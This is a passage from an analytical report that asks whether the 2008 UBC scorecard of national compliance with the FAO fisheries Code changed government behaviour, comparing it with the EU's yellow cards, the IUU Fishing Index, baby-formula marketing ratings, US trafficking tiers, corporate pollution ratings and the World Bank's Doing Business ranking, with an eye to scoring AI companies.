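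The correlation between the scores and governance makes it less clear that the audit measured compliance with the fisheries code. Any valid measure of compliance should correlate with governance, because a state that enforces its laws in general will tend to enforce its fishing laws. But the scorers may also have been measuring governance itself. Well-run states publish statutes, catch statistics and management plans that scorers in Vancouver can find and read. The scorers also knew which countries had good reputations and may have let that decide doubtful cases. Both explanations are probably partly right, but we can't tell from the correlation how much each contributes. A scorecard for AI companies would have the same problem if the companies with the largest policy teams published the most for scorers to read.

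The exceptions are the best evidence that the audit measured something specific to fisheries. EU countries scored lower than their governance would predict, while Namibia and South Africa scored higher. A scorer guided by reputation alone would probably not have scored Namibia above Denmark. Pitcher and colleagues noted that these exceptions recurred with the other indices, but this adds little confirmation because the indices resemble one another. A country that scores higher than one index predicts will usually score higher than the others predict too.

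The team also found that scores were lower where the sea held more species, which they called the opposite of what was desirable. Governance may explain this too, since many of the waters with the most species are tropical and belong to poorer countries with weaker governments.

A better test would be whether, among countries with similar governance scores, those that scored higher on the Code had healthier fish stocks. The 2008 report contains no such comparison.

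### Would other scorers have agreed?

Iceland, one of the top six, was among the 20 countries without external validation. Pitcher and colleagues did not report how much the validators' comments changed the scores of the other 33, which would have helped readers estimate the likely errors in the remaining 20. The internal checks don't provide such an estimate either. No reviewer scored a country from scratch, so nobody knows how much two scorers working separately would have differed. UBC's library lists the volume of country reports by Pitcher and colleagues as "unreviewed".

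WWF's role is another reason for caution. It supported the audit, and one of its managers, Katherine Short, co-wrote the 2008 report. WWF campaigns for better fisheries management, and the report ends with a suggestion that governments turn Article 7 into a binding agreement. Low scores supported the case for doing so. Nothing published suggests that WWF altered a score, and Pitcher had written the questions several years before WWF became involved. Still, a government that disliked its score could easily cite WWF's involvement as a reason to dismiss it.

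The best outside check on the UBC scores covers only one question. For *Management Effectiveness of the World's Marine Fisheries* (2009), Mora, Myers and colleagues surveyed fisheries experts in 2007 and 2008. They contacted over 13,000 people and received 1,188 usable replies, with at least one from every coastal country. Like the UBC audit, their survey asked whether a country was rebuilding its depleted stocks. Across 28 countries, the experts' answers correlated with the UBC scores at 0.74, but were generally more optimistic than the scores.

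That is good agreement between two quite different methods, but it is little evidence about the other 43 questions. Pitcher co-wrote both studies. Mora and colleagues also used only the countries whose UBC data they considered reliable enough, so agreement may well have been worse for the other countries. The experts they surveyed may also have shared the scorers' preconceptions about which countries are well run.

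The audit can probably distinguish countries with scores as far apart as Norway's and Nigeria's, but it can't reliably rank adjacent countries in the middle of the table. Pitcher and colleagues drew a similar conclusion about the individual fields, where they thought the broad groups were distinct but the exact order was uncertain.

### Two thirds of the catch, or two fifths?

In the table of catches published by Pitcher and colleagues, the 28 countries that failed to comply with the Code landed about 33 million tonnes in 1999, a little under 40 percent of the world total of 84 million. The table does not support the statement in their conclusions that countries that fail to comply take more than two thirds of the world's catch. China took 17 percent, but it was not among the 28.

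"Failing to comply" may have had a broader meaning, but if it covers all 47 countries outside the top six, the share is about 83 percent, not two thirds. Common Dreams (2009) reported the 28 countries' share as "more than 40%", which is close to the figure in the table.

The audit also contains smaller errors. In several places the text refers to 32 countries instead of 53. One passage counts 30 developing countries and another counts 20. The summary of findings on illegal fishing gives over a third of countries an unequivocal fail, while the detailed analysis lists 16, or 30 percent. Most of these errors look like remnants of earlier drafts, and they don't change any country's score. But the audit graded governments partly on the quality of their paperwork, and a hostile ministry could have used the mistakes to discredit it.

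The choice of pass mark matters more. Pitcher and colleagues argued that slightly moving the lines at 40 and 70 would leave the results just as serious. They were right about the upper line, since no country came near it. The count of 28 failures is less secure, because the average country scored just above 40 and a small change in the lower line could move several countries across it.

### A single snapshot of 2003 to 2005

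Most of the data came from 2003 to 2005, eight to ten years after governments adopted the Code, although the report's subtitle is *Twelve years fishing under the UN Code*. Despite later corrections, the scorers left out recent monitoring improvements in Indonesia and Morocco because they were too new to rate. Herdson made a similar point about Europe, where new policies on discards and the marine environment came after most of the scoring, although none was yet in effect.

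A more serious limitation is that nobody had scored the same countries in 1995. Norway may have managed its fisheries just as well before the Code existed, and a country with a score of 30 may have risen from 10. The audit could therefore measure how closely countries' conduct matched the Code, but not how much the Code had changed that conduct.

At about the same time, FAO commissioned a different kind of review, Hosch's (2009) *Analysis of the Implementation and Impact of the FAO Code of Conduct*, which compared fisheries and fish farming before the Code with their state 13 years later. Hosch found few fundamental changes in fisheries but broad improvements in the management and environmental practices of fish farms. Practical action had been slow in many areas. Hosch credited the Code with some of the progress against illegal fishing, but did not think it reasonable to quantify the wider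 changes and attribute them mainly to the Code.

This before-and-after comparison has a baseline, which the UBC audit lacks. But much else changed in fishing between 1995 and 2008, including a new UN treaty on fish stocks that cross national boundaries, and Hosch could not observe what would have happened without the Code.

### Hosch and colleagues' assessment of nine countries

The closest thing to a rival audit is Hosch, Ferraro and Failler's *The 1995 FAO Code of Conduct for Responsible Fisheries* (2011). For the international research project ECOST, they examined whether nine countries had adopted the Code and then carried it out: China, Thailand, Vietnam, Senegal, Guinea-Bissau, Guinea, Jamaica, the Dominican Republic, and Trinidad and Tobago. They found that the countries had almost unanimously endorsed the Code's principles and written them into policies and laws, but had been much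 less successful at curbing illegal fishing and excess capacity, where effective measures would have had economic and political drawbacks. Hosch and colleagues blamed administrative inertia, weak political will and short-sighted economics.

The UBC team had scored four of the nine countries. Thailand, Vietnam and Senegal failed overall. China did not, but it clearly failed on illegal fishing, as did Thailand and Vietnam. The two assessments' findings on practice are therefore broadly consistent, including on which problems were hardest.

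The two studies differ more about what countries had put on paper. Hosch and colleagues found nearly universal adoption, whereas the UBC team failed Thailand and Vietnam even on data and procedures, which it counted as intentions. This is probably because the two teams set different tests. A policy document that endorses the Code's principles is evidence of adoption, but a general endorsement would earn few points from the UBC team, which scored plans on specific contents, such as long-term objectives, and on the procedures behind them, such as verified catch statistics.

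Nine countries are too few to confirm the UBC ranking, and none was a wealthy fishing power like Norway or Japan. The agreement is still useful because Hosch and colleagues used a separate design. It also weakens the suspicion that the UBC team found poor implementation only because it chose harsh criteria.

### Did higher scorers fish more sustainably?

Pitcher and colleagues called compliance with Article 7 "both necessary and sufficient" for sustainable fisheries, but the audit did not test this claim. Coll, Libralato and colleagues tested it in *Sustainability implications of honouring the Code of Conduct for Responsible Fisheries* (2013) by comparing the UBC scores with changes in five ecological indicators between the 1990s and the early 2000s.

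Two of the indicators are the total catch and the average position in the food chain of the fish caught, which is usually higher for large predators such as tuna and cod. The third is the amount of plant growth, mostly plankton, needed to feed the fish in the catch. Most energy is lost at each step up the food chain. If a tenth of it passes from one step to the next, a tonne of fish one step higher needs ten times as much plankton.

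The fourth indicator, the loss in production index, compares the energy that fishing removes with the plant growth in the same waters, adjusting for where the catch sits in the food chain. The fifth is the probability that a country's fishing is sustainable, which researchers estimate by comparing the country's index with those of well-studied ecosystems already classed as overfished or sustainably fished.

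In countries with higher Code scores, loss in production fell and the probability of sustainable fishing rose, while total catch and the plant growth needed to support it went down. Countries that scored below about 4 out of 10 showed further damage to their ecosystems. This threshold is close to the UBC team's fail line, which gives that line some support it lacked in 2008.

Individual countries fitted the pattern fairly well. CSIC's *Sustainable fishing is profitable*, an account by the Spanish research council where Coll worked, lists the ten countries or coasts that improved most between 1990 and 2003. Eight belonged to countries that passed the UBC audit, including Namibia and Chile, and the other two were Ecuador and Russia's Pacific coast. Of seven countries whose fishing became less sustainable, five failed the audit. The other two, Iceland and South Africa, were near the top of the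 UBC table. CSIC's *La pesca sostenible es rentable* (2013) also lists Malaysia, which outscored several European countries in the audit, among the three least sustainable in 2003.

The timing makes it hard to conclude that compliance caused the improvement. The catch data end in 2003 and the UBC scores describe 2003 to 2005, so the improvement largely came before the period the scores cover. Countries with high scores may have been following the Code for years. But a recovery could also have raised a country's score, because the audit scored countries directly on whether depleted stocks were recovering.

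The five indicators are also not fully independent. If the mix of species stays the same, a smaller catch lowers the plant growth required and the loss in production, and raises the estimated probability of sustainable fishing. Four of the five can therefore improve just because a country lands fewer fish. A catch can shrink because of good management or because a stock has collapsed. Mora and colleagues, who used the same probability, argued that it helps to tell these cases apart, but the probability is calculated from catches and plant growth, without any direct count of the fish left in the water.

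Two of the five authors, Pitcher and Sergi Tudela of WWF, had also worked on the audit. Pitcher designed it, and Tudela validated at least one country's scores. Their involvement doesn't invalidate the result, but an outside team would be freer to report that the scores predict nothing.

Mora and colleagues' own results complicate the link between compliance and sustainability. They examined how the probability of sustainable fishing in 2004 varied with six features of management and with national wealth. Transparent policymaking made the largest difference, by which they meant that governments followed scientific advice, consulted those affected and resisted corruption and political pressure. The probability was 88 percent in waters with the most transparent policymaking and 73 percent elsewhere. In the less transparent group, even modest fishing subsidies were associated with a drop from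 78 to 67 percent. Scientific quality, enforcement and fleet capacity made no significant difference once the analysis accounted for transparency.

Both results could be right, because Mora and colleagues compared different waters in one year, while Coll and colleagues looked at changes over time. Many of the UBC audit's 44 questions covered science, enforcement and fleets, and only a few covered how governments reach their decisions. If Mora and colleagues are right, the answers to those few questions may be a better guide to the future of a country's fish than its overall score.

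## What changed in fisheries after the scores were published

No government appears to have said publicly that it changed its fisheries policy because of its UBC score, and no one seems to have repeated the full audit. Governments did agree on binding rules against illegal fishing in the same years. One of these, an EU regulation, pushed several countries with failing scores into reform, but the EU adopted it before the UBC team published its results.

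### A week of headlines

Most newspapers learned of the December 2008 report by Pitcher and colleagues from a two-page commentary that the researchers published in *Nature* on 5 February 2009. Coverage was wide and often careless. Heilprin (2009), for example, wrote that six countries scored above 60 percent, though even Norway only reached about 60. The trade press focused on countries that had scored well. FiskerForum's *Norway regarded as best in report on responsible fishing* (2009) led with Norway's first place and reported the researchers' suggestion that foreign aid had helped Namibia reach sixth.

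Pitcher told Global Issues that he hoped the analysis would push the EU "to clean up its act". The day after the results came out, the European Commission proposed a plan to protect sharks, which would have set catch limits in line with scientific advice. Black (2009) pointed out in *Fin words, bright waters* that the timing was pure accident.

The same goes for Britain, which passed a major marine law in November 2009, nine months after newspapers reported its 14th place. The bill was already before Parliament when those reports appeared. The fisheries biologist Doug Herdson told the Science Media Centre that February that the bill, once enacted, should bring British policy much closer to the Code.

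Even Norway, which ranked first, seems to have done little to publicize its result. The Norwegian Ministry of Fisheries and Coastal Affairs' *Press releases*, a list of its English-language announcements from about 2006 to 2010, includes quota deals, a sunken submarine and several successes against illegal fishing, but nothing on Norway's first place. This is weak evidence, since the ministry may have announced the result in Norwegian. Still, a government that thought the ranking mattered abroad would probably have mentioned it in English.

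In early 2009 Norway proposed international guidelines on discards, one of the areas where countries scored worst in the audit. But it had been pressing for stricter discard rules since before the report appeared, and it had less reason than almost any other country to be embarrassed by its score.

### FAO's members discuss their questionnaire

FAO's Committee on Fisheries met in Rome a month after the *Nature* commentary, with 113 members present. The meeting was the obvious place for a government to defend its score or attack the method, but FAO's *Report of the twenty-eighth session of the Committee on Fisheries* (2009) records a long discussion of the Code without mentioning the audit. Many members were disappointed that only 33 percent had answered the latest questionnaire, and they agreed to keep sending it every two years. They also welcomed the study FAO had commissioned from Hosch.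 Some warned that failure to implement the Code might undermine FAO.

Session reports are summaries that governments approve, so a delegate may have raised the audit without the report mentioning it. But FAO's governing bodies were slow to notice the audit elsewhere too. In April 2010, FAO's Programme Committee chose to have the organisation's support for the Code evaluated, partly on the grounds that no independent assessment of the Code's implementation had yet taken place, although the UBC report had been public for sixteen months.

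The resulting 2012 FAO evaluation discussed the audit and broadly endorsed it. Katherine Short of WWF, who had co-written the UBC report, sat on the expert panel that commented on the evaluation's draft. Her role makes the endorsement a little less independent than it looks, though the evaluators were independent consultants and may well have reached the same view without the panel.

Those evaluators recommended that FAO work with its members to develop objective indicators and benchmarks for progress on the Code. This was the closest FAO came to adopting something like the UBC method. In September 2012, FAO's management accepted the recommendation on monitoring only in part. It said that work on such indicators had been going on since 1995, depended on the willingness of member countries, and would need money from outside the regular budget.

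The evaluators also recommended a plain-language version of the Code with national examples of good and bad practice. Management answered that examples of bad practice "might not be acceptable to the Members" and preferred to describe the benefits of success. An organisation that hesitates to name even one country as a bad example is unlikely to publish scores for 53. The members' preferences do not seem to have changed much since. According to FAO (2022), the Committee had asked the organisation at its previous session to preserve the core purpose of the questionnaire.

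The UBC team intended its scores as a baseline for measuring later improvement, which would require scoring the countries again. The first round had taken several years and WWF's support, and no institution was obliged to pay for another.

### Should Article 7 become a treaty?

Pitcher and colleagues mainly recommended that donors aim fisheries aid at specific failures to comply, such as weak monitoring, and that governments use Article 7 as the draft of a binding treaty on all aspects of fisheries management. They argued that the Code had to be voluntary in the early 1990s to win unanimous support, but that scientists and governments had since come to agree on the damage from overfishing and the need to curb illegal catches. They thought twelve years of poor compliance showed that the voluntary approach was not working.

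*Irresponsible fisheries*, a post on the environmental law blog Legal Planet, interpreted the proposal as a call for real regulation. It argued that states' compliance would fall short of their good intentions until there were credible sanctions for failure or substantial rewards for success. It cited voluntary controls on ships' ballast water in the Great Lakes, which had disappointed in the same way.

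That condition matters more than the treaty's legal status. The EU's rules on waste and discards were already binding, yet the UBC team found that fleets widely ignored them. Pitcher and colleagues conceded that legislation alone would not guarantee high compliance. A treaty also binds only the states that join it, and those with the worst records have the most reason to stay out. However, courts, customs officers and trading partners can enforce a binding text, unlike a voluntary code that says only what states "should" do.

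Governments have not negotiated a treaty based on Article 7. They have continued with what Pitcher and colleagues called piecemeal initiatives. For instance, a World Trade Organization agreement bans subsidies for illegal fishing and for fishing overfished stocks. Members adopted it in 2022 after two decades of talks, and it came into force in September 2025.

### Closing the ports

The most important of the piecemeal treaties is the Port State Measures Agreement, which FAO's members approved on 22 November 2009, nine months after the *Nature* commentary. It requires foreign fishing vessels to ask permission before entering port and to declare their catch. If the port state has good evidence of illegal fishing, it can refuse a vessel entry, or refuse to let it land fish or refuel. The agreement focuses on ports because patrols at sea are expensive and easy to dodge, while all fish must come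 ashore somewhere.

The dates rule out the UBC audit as the origin of the port state measures agreement. In *Port State Measures*, a speech from the first half of 2008, Norway's fisheries minister, Helga Pedersen, traced the agreement to a voluntary FAO model scheme of 2005. A UN conference called for a binding version in 2006, FAO's Committee on Fisheries backed the idea in March 2007, and experts had a full draft by September. Negotiators could have read the UBC team's country reports, which had been available since 2006, but Pedersen credited the model scheme and the experience of regional bodies.

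One of those bodies, the North East Atlantic Fisheries Commission, had introduced its own port controls in May 2007. According to Pedersen, overfishing of cod in the Barents Sea fell by more than 60,000 tonnes between 2005 and 2007. The Norwegian Ministry of Fisheries and Coastal Affairs later put the fall at 84 percent by 2008 and reported no illegal cod fishing in 2009.

Port controls cannot have caused the whole decline, because about 23,000 tonnes of it came in 2006, before they started. The remaining 37,000 tonnes or so came in 2007, when Norway and Russia were also tightening their joint enforcement. Some of the suspect transport ships moved elsewhere, and Pedersen's maps showed more of them heading for West Africa. Even so, this is better evidence of an effect than any available for the UBC scores, because officials estimated this illegal catch every year, before and after the controls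 began.

The global agreement has been slower. It needed 25 parties to come into force and reached that point only in June 2016. China, which has the world's largest fishing fleet, joined in 2025. At the 2009 session in Rome, some members had warned that an agreement under FAO's constitution would exclude "an important fishing entity". They presumably meant Taiwan, which is not an FAO member and failed the UBC audit.

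### Yellow cards and red cards

The EU is one of the world's largest seafood markets, and its regulation on illegal fishing sets conditions for selling there. The Commission proposed the regulation in October 2007, and ministers adopted it on 29 September 2008, more than two months before the UBC report. It took effect on 1 January 2010. Since then, wild-caught sea fish from outside the EU has needed a certificate from the fishing vessel's flag country confirming that the catch was legal.

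A certificate is only as reliable as the government that validates it, so the Commission also assesses governments. It starts with informal talks and visits. If it finds serious failings, it issues a formal warning, or yellow card, with a list of reforms and usually six months to make progress, during which trade continues. If the country does too little, the Commission gives it a red card, and EU members must refuse fish caught by its vessels. The Commission lifts a country's card once it reforms.

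By the end of 2024, the Commission had carded nine of the countries that the UBC team had scored.

| Country | UBC result | First yellow card | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sri Lanka | Fail | November 2012 | Red card October 2014; lifted June 2016 |
| Ghana | Fail | November 2013 | Lifted October 2015; second yellow card June 2021 |
| South Korea | Not a fail | November 2013 | Lifted April 2015 |
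| Philippines | Fail | June 2014 | Lifted April 2015 |
| Thailand | Fail | April 2015 | Lifted January 2019 |
| Taiwan | Fail | October 2015 | Lifted June 2019 |
| Vietnam | Fail | October 2017 | Still in place at the end of 2024 |
| Ecuador | Fail | October 2019 | Still in place at the end of 2024 |
| Senegal | Fail | May 2024 | Still in place at the end of 2024 |

Of the 41 audited countries outside the EU in 2008, 26 had failed. The Commission carded eight of those 26, or 31 percent, but only one of the other 15. The overlap suggests that the UBC team measured something that a well-staffed regulator also recognised as a problem. It doesn't show that officials in Brussels consulted the UBC scores, because both assessments covered laws, fleet controls and enforcement, and both would tend to flag countries with weak government.

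The table also shows weaknesses in the card system. Ghana needed a second warning less than six years after the Commission lifted its first. Vietnam spent more than seven years on a yellow card without either satisfying the Commission or losing its market, and a warning that goes unenforced for that long may lose its effect. The Commission had not carded China or Russia by the end of 2024, which suggests that size offers some protection. Unofficial scorers are freer to give a large trading partner a bad mark.

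### Thailand, before and after the card

Thailand is the best case for comparing the two kinds of pressure, because it received both. At the time of the audit, its main fisheries law dated from 1947. Pitcher and colleagues noted that Thailand was drafting a new one with help from FAO and foreign experts. They also cited reports that Thai fleets made 4,000 illegal incursions a day into neighbours' waters. The 1947 law stayed in force for another six years after the failing score was published.

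The Commission began talks with the Thai authorities in 2011 and issued a yellow card on 21 April 2015. Within two weeks the military government had set up a command centre against illegal fishing. The legislature had passed a new law to replace the 1947 one shortly before the card, but in November 2015 the government replaced the new law with a tougher emergency decree. Fines under the decree could reach 30 million baht, then a little over 800,000 US dollars. Larger boats had to carry satellite tracking, and inspectors at new port centres checked papers and crews as vessels left and returned. Thailand joined the Port State Measures Agreement in May 2016. The Commission lifted the card on 8 January 2019.

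Thailand had spent years drafting a law, then passed a strict one about seven months after the warning. This is hard to explain without the card, which came with a list of demands, a deadline and a visible cost. The UBC score had none of these. A Thai official reading it in 2009 would have learned that the country was doing badly on dozens of subjects, but not which ones to fix or by when.

Thailand also faced pressure from outside the card process. In 2014 and 2015 journalists exposed forced labour on Thai boats, and in June 2014 the US State Department moved Thailand to the lowest tier of its ranking on human trafficking. Foreign supermarkets were asking questions too. The generals who had taken power in May 2014 could also legislate by decree, over the objections of boat owners whom an elected government might have had to placate. A country with a functioning parliament might have taken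 much longer to respond to the same card.

The reforms are also easier to document than their effect on fish. The Commission lifted the card because Thailand had changed its laws and built a system of controls, steps that the UBC team would have counted partly as intentions. The reforms may not last. In December 2024, after years of lobbying by the fishing industry, the lower house of Thailand's parliament voted to relax parts of the decree.

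### A scorecard that somebody did repeat

The closest successor to the UBC audit is the IUU (illegal, unreported and unregulated) Fishing Index. Poseidon, a British fisheries consultancy, produces it with the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime, a research organisation in Geneva. It scores 152 coastal states from 1 (best) to 5 (worst) on 40 indicators. The indicators cover how exposed a country is to illegal fishing, how much appears to occur, and how the government responds.

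The index is narrower than the UBC audit because it leaves out most of Article 7's provisions on fleets, waste and fishing communities. Its great advantage is that it has been repeated. The average country scored 2.29 in 2019, 2.24 in 2021 and 2.28 in 2023, which is almost no change on a scale of four points. China had the worst score in all three editions, although the UBC team, which scored it on much more than illegal fishing, had not given it an overall fail.

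Publishing the index could have an effect even if the average score stays flat, because the index's design makes large movements unlikely. One indicator of exposure is the size of a country's coastal waters, which its government cannot reduce. Other indicators record whether a country has joined the Port State Measures Agreement or holds an EU card. A country that reforms under EU pressure will therefore also improve its index score, and crediting the index with that reform would reverse cause and effect.

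### What the state of fish stocks can't tell us

A 2025 FAO review classed 35.5 percent of the world's marine fish stocks as overfished. The comparable figure for 2009, the year of the *Nature* commentary, was 29.9 percent. Neither this rise nor a fall of the same size would be good evidence of the audit's effect on overfishing.

Part of the difference may come from FAO's new method for the 2025 review, which assessed 2,570 separate stocks, many more than before. The percentage also gives small and huge stocks equal weight, and it describes stocks rather than governments, several of which may share the same fish. Warming seas, fuel prices, subsidies and demand affect stocks as well as management does, and a depleted stock can take a decade or more to recover even when it is managed well.

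Even with better data on fish, the audit's design would make it hard to tell whether the scores had any effect. The UBC team measured each country only once. It also scored every country that landed more than 150,000 tonnes a year, which was sensible for coverage but left no unscored large fishing nations for comparison. The countries it left out were small, with different fleets and problems.

A second audit would have allowed at least one fair test of whether the word "fail" shames governments into action. If it does, countries that scored just under the pass mark of 40 percent in 2008 should have improved faster than those just above it, since the two groups were otherwise much alike. Peru and Poland, which head the team's list of failures, apparently missed it narrowly. But the 53 countries' scores ranged from 9 to 60 percent, and only a handful were within a few points of 40, so a change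 of government in one or two of them could have outweighed any effect of the label.

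## What scored reviews changed in other fields

Organisations in other fields have repeated their scored reviews for years, so researchers can check what the scored parties did next. The closest parallel to scoring AI companies is in the baby formula industry, where an outside reviewer scores companies rather than governments against a voluntary international code.

### Scoring the companies that sell baby formula

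The member states of the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted the International Code of Marketing of Breast-milk Substitutes in 1981, out of concern that formula marketing was displacing breastfeeding. Under this code, companies should not advertise formula to the public or promote it through hospitals and clinics. Article 11 makes manufacturers responsible for monitoring their own marketing. By March 2024, 146 governments had written at least some of the code's provisions into law, according to Dairy Business MEA's *WHO report highlights gaps in implementation of Breast-Milk Substitute marketing regulations* (2024).

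The Access to Nutrition Initiative (ATNI), a nonprofit funded by governments and philanthropies, has scored the largest formula makers since 2013. ATNI's *BMS Marketing Index 2024* (2024) covers 18 companies with about 76 percent of world sales. Half of a company's score comes from its policies and management systems, and half from how it markets formula in up to five countries. The UBC team similarly separated intentions from implementation.

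For the policy half, ATNI's analysts read public documents on 11 topics, such as advertising, gifts to health workers and lobbying. Companies can comment on a draft and submit internal documents under a non-disclosure agreement. Eight companies did so, and all eight finished with a higher policy score than in the draft. Readers can't tell whether the other ten had nothing to add or chose not to respond. ATNI then deducts points if a policy does not apply everywhere or to every product. These deductions cut Danone's policy score from 56 to 39 percent and apparently cut Reckitt's by more than half.

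ATNI scores the conduct half by counting violations. In 2023 it monitored websites and social media for eight weeks and traditional advertising for six months, and checked the labels of recently launched products. A company scores 100 percent in a country if it has no violations there, 66 percent for one to ten, 33 percent for 11 to 20, and 0 for more than 20. ATNI then averages the scores across countries.

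ATNI sent no one to shops or clinics for the 2024 edition because it could not afford fieldwork in five countries. If a salesperson had handed out samples on a maternity ward, the company's conduct score would therefore not have changed, although its policy on such gifts counted toward its policy score.

The conduct scale is also crude. Danone scored 0 in Indonesia with 148 violations and would still have scored 0 with 120 fewer. Hain Celestial, an American company with about 1 percent of the US market and no formula policy, scored 66 percent because ATNI counted only five violations, one for each label it examined. Those labels broke the code in ten places each on average, the worst rate of any company. Conduct made up half of the overall score, so Hain Celestial got 33 points for it and came second overall with almost no written policy.

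FrieslandCampina, a Dutch dairy company, ranked first with 37 percent. It scored 64 percent for policy and 11 percent for conduct. Eight companies scored 0 overall.

### Did formula makers improve?

Nestlé's total score rose from 36 percent in 2016 to 45 in 2018 and 57 in 2021, according to ATNI (2021). All of the gain came from its conduct score, which rose from 16 to 33 to 66 percent, while its policy score fell from 55 to 48. Danone's total rose from 46 percent in 2018 to 68 in 2021, according to NutraIngredients' *Danone tops responsible marketing list* (2021). These figures suggest that companies ATNI kept scoring were behaving much better.

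The 2024 edition makes that hard to believe. Nestlé's conduct score dropped to 7 percent, and Danone's was 8 percent. Marketing had probably not become that much worse in three years. ATNI's *Breast-Milk Substitutes and Complementary Foods Marketing Index 2021* (2021) looked at Mexico and the Philippines, and noted that national rules there went beyond the formula code. For 2024, ATNI switched to China, Germany, Indonesia, the United States and Vietnam, and began scoring raw counts of violations without adjusting for company size. Some of the earlier rise may have come from strict local law, and much of the fall from the new method, so the conduct scores don't show a trend in either direction.

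Changes in written policies are easier to track. Before the 2021 edition, Reckitt published a much fuller policy and KraftHeinz shared its marketing charter with ATNI for the first time. Between 2021 and 2024, FrieslandCampina and Nestlé extended their rules on infant formula to every market, although Nestlé still left out formulas for special medical purposes. H&H, which ATNI scored for the first time in 2024, had a policy dated 2023, the year of the research. ATNI's questions cover these points, so the scores probably had some influence, but campaigners and national regulators were also pressing for the same changes.

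ATNI scored two Chinese companies, Feihe and Yili, in 2021 and 2024. Both times, the companies ignored its requests, and ATNI found no policy at either. They sell all their formula in China, where a ranking by a Western-funded nonprofit may matter little to customers or officials.

### An index that companies wanted to join

FTSE4Good is a family of stock indexes for companies that meet certain environmental and social standards. For years it excluded every infant formula maker. FTSE, the company that compiles the indexes, explained in a letter that this left it with no way to engage with these companies. In other industries, FTSE had found that once leading companies could meet a standard, they competed to do so, and FTSE could then raise the standard.

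In September 2010 FTSE approved listing criteria for formula makers, covering policies, lobbying, management systems, reporting and verification. Nestlé was the first company to qualify and joined in March 2011 (FTSE, 2013). FTSE (2011) warned that Nestlé could lose its place if inspectors found poor practice and the company failed to improve. The accounting firm PwC carried out the checks under FTSE's direction. For its *FTSE4Good Breast Milk Substitutes Marketing Criteria Assessment* (2014), PwC sent staff to Nestlé's head office and to Malaysia and Angola, which had no law on formula marketing.

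Baby Milk Action, a British campaign group, called the process flawed. It reported that Nestlé's chairman had presented the listing as proof of compliance with marketing requirements, and that FTSE had asked the company more than once to stop misrepresenting the listing (Baby Milk Action, 2014). A pass mark below full compliance gives companies a reachable target, but it also lets them present a pass as more than it is.

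It isn't clear how much Nestlé changed to qualify, since FTSE had deliberately chosen criteria that a leading company could meet. By 2021 Danone and Reckitt were also in the index, which fits FTSE's theory about competition. That year ATNI began giving its findings on conduct to FTSE Russell, by then FTSE's name, to use in deciding whether the three companies should stay in the index, according to ATNI's *BMS/CF Chapter Global Index 2021* (2021). ATNI's score could therefore affect a company's place in the index, which ATNI had no power to decide itself.

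### American grades for fighting human trafficking

Every year since 2001, the US State Department has graded other governments on their efforts against human trafficking, from Tier 1 (best) to Tier 3 (worst). In 2004 it added a watch list just above Tier 3. It placed Thailand in Tier 3 in 2014. Countries with bad grades can lose US aid, but presidents have usually waived the penalty.

Kelley and Simmons, in *Politics by Number* (2015), asked whether the grades led countries to make trafficking a crime. They followed up to 160 countries from 2000 to 2011, and 107 of these passed a full criminal law in that time. Their statistical model estimates how likely a country without such a law is to pass one in a given year, after allowing for other influences such as civil liberties, women's share of parliamentary seats and what neighbouring countries have done.

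Countries in the report were about 3.6 to 3.9 times as likely to pass a law in any given year as countries outside it. The estimate is rough, because the standard error on the 3.6 figure implies a 95 percent range of about 1.9 to 7. The results by grade, again compared with ungraded countries, were as follows.

| Grade | Likelihood of passing a law in a given year |
|---|---|
| Tier 1 | 2.6 to 3.4 times |
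| Tier 2 | 1.7 to 1.9 times |
| Watch list | 4.6 to 4.9 times |
| Tier 3 | 7.2 to 8.2 times |

The jump between Tier 2 and the watch list suggests that governments cared about falling below a visible line. Falling below it for the first time roughly doubled the likelihood of a new law three years later but had no clear effect in the first year, a plausible delay given how long legislatures take to act.

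Tier 1 governments were more likely than Tier 2 governments to pass laws against trafficking, even though they should have felt the least shame. Kelley and Simmons suggest that they wanted to keep their good grade. But governments that earn the top grade may care more about trafficking, and might have passed these laws anyway.

The same problem affects the whole study, because the State Department did not choose countries at random. In the early years it left out countries with too little information or fewer than about 100 known cases, and a government with few known cases has less reason to pass a law. Kelley and Simmons tested for this and found that the measured scale of trafficking did not predict new laws. Their main results also held when they dropped EU countries and, separately, the first four years of data. They still concede that they can't establish causation from the statistics.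 A 2000 UN treaty also required its parties to criminalise trafficking, and countries that ratified it were nearly twice as likely to pass a new law.

The outcome is also the passage of a law, which the UBC team would have counted as an intention. Kelley and Simmons did not measure whether police arrested more traffickers or whether fewer people were trafficked.

### Polluters with bad ratings

KLD, an American rating agency now part of MSCI, rated companies for investors who wanted to avoid irresponsible ones. In the early 2000s it began rating many more companies. Chatterji and Toffel (2010), in *How firms respond to being rated*, treated this expansion as a natural experiment because the newly rated companies had done nothing to prompt their ratings. They compared several hundred firms' toxic emissions before and after the expansion.

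A study of environmental ratings, which measured conduct where the trafficking study did not, found that poorly rated companies went on to improve more than the others. The response was stronger where improvement cost less, and in heavily regulated industries, where companies had more to gain from looking environmentally responsible.

But chance could explain part of the result. A plant that has an unusually dirty year will tend to get a bad rating and then return to normal. Comparing it with unrated firms corrects for this only if those firms started out equally dirty. *Do Favorable ESG Ratings Lead to More Socially Responsible Behavior?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2022), which summarises a later study, reports that firms with favourable ratings in KLD's first assessments in the early 1990s went on to perform worse. Bad ratings may push firms to improve and good ones may let them relax, but random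 variation would produce the same pattern.

Researchers don't agree on whether the grade itself matters. Chicago Booth's *One Way to Tame Polluters* describes work by the sociologists Amanda Sharkey and Patricia Bromley on companies that KLD began rating between 2001 and 2004. They found that companies responded to being rated, whatever rating they received. If so, scrutiny may cause part of the effect that Chatterji and Toffel attribute to bad marks.

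The ratings were not very good either. Chatterji, Levine and Toffel, in *How Well Do Social Ratings Actually Measure Corporate Social Responsibility?*, found that KLD's environmental "concerns" summarised a firm's past record fairly well and slightly predicted its later pollution, but its "strengths" did not predict pollution. Companies can apparently respond even to a flawed rating, which is reassuring but also worrying, because they may put their effort into the wrong things.

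### The World Bank's ranking of red tape

From 2006, the World Bank's annual *Doing Business* report ranked countries on how easy their rules made it to run a small or medium-sized business. The ranking eventually covered 190 countries. A country rose if tasks such as registering a company or getting a building permit took fewer steps, fewer days and less money.

Doshi, Kelley and Simmons (2019), in *The Power of Ranking*, collected several kinds of evidence that governments cared about the World Bank's Ease of Doing Business index. They found 51 English-language news stories from 2016 alone that quoted senior officials of 26 countries on the index. Officials from half of the countries had publicly committed to a target rank. President Vladimir Putin wanted Russia to rise from 120th in 2011 to 20th in 2018.

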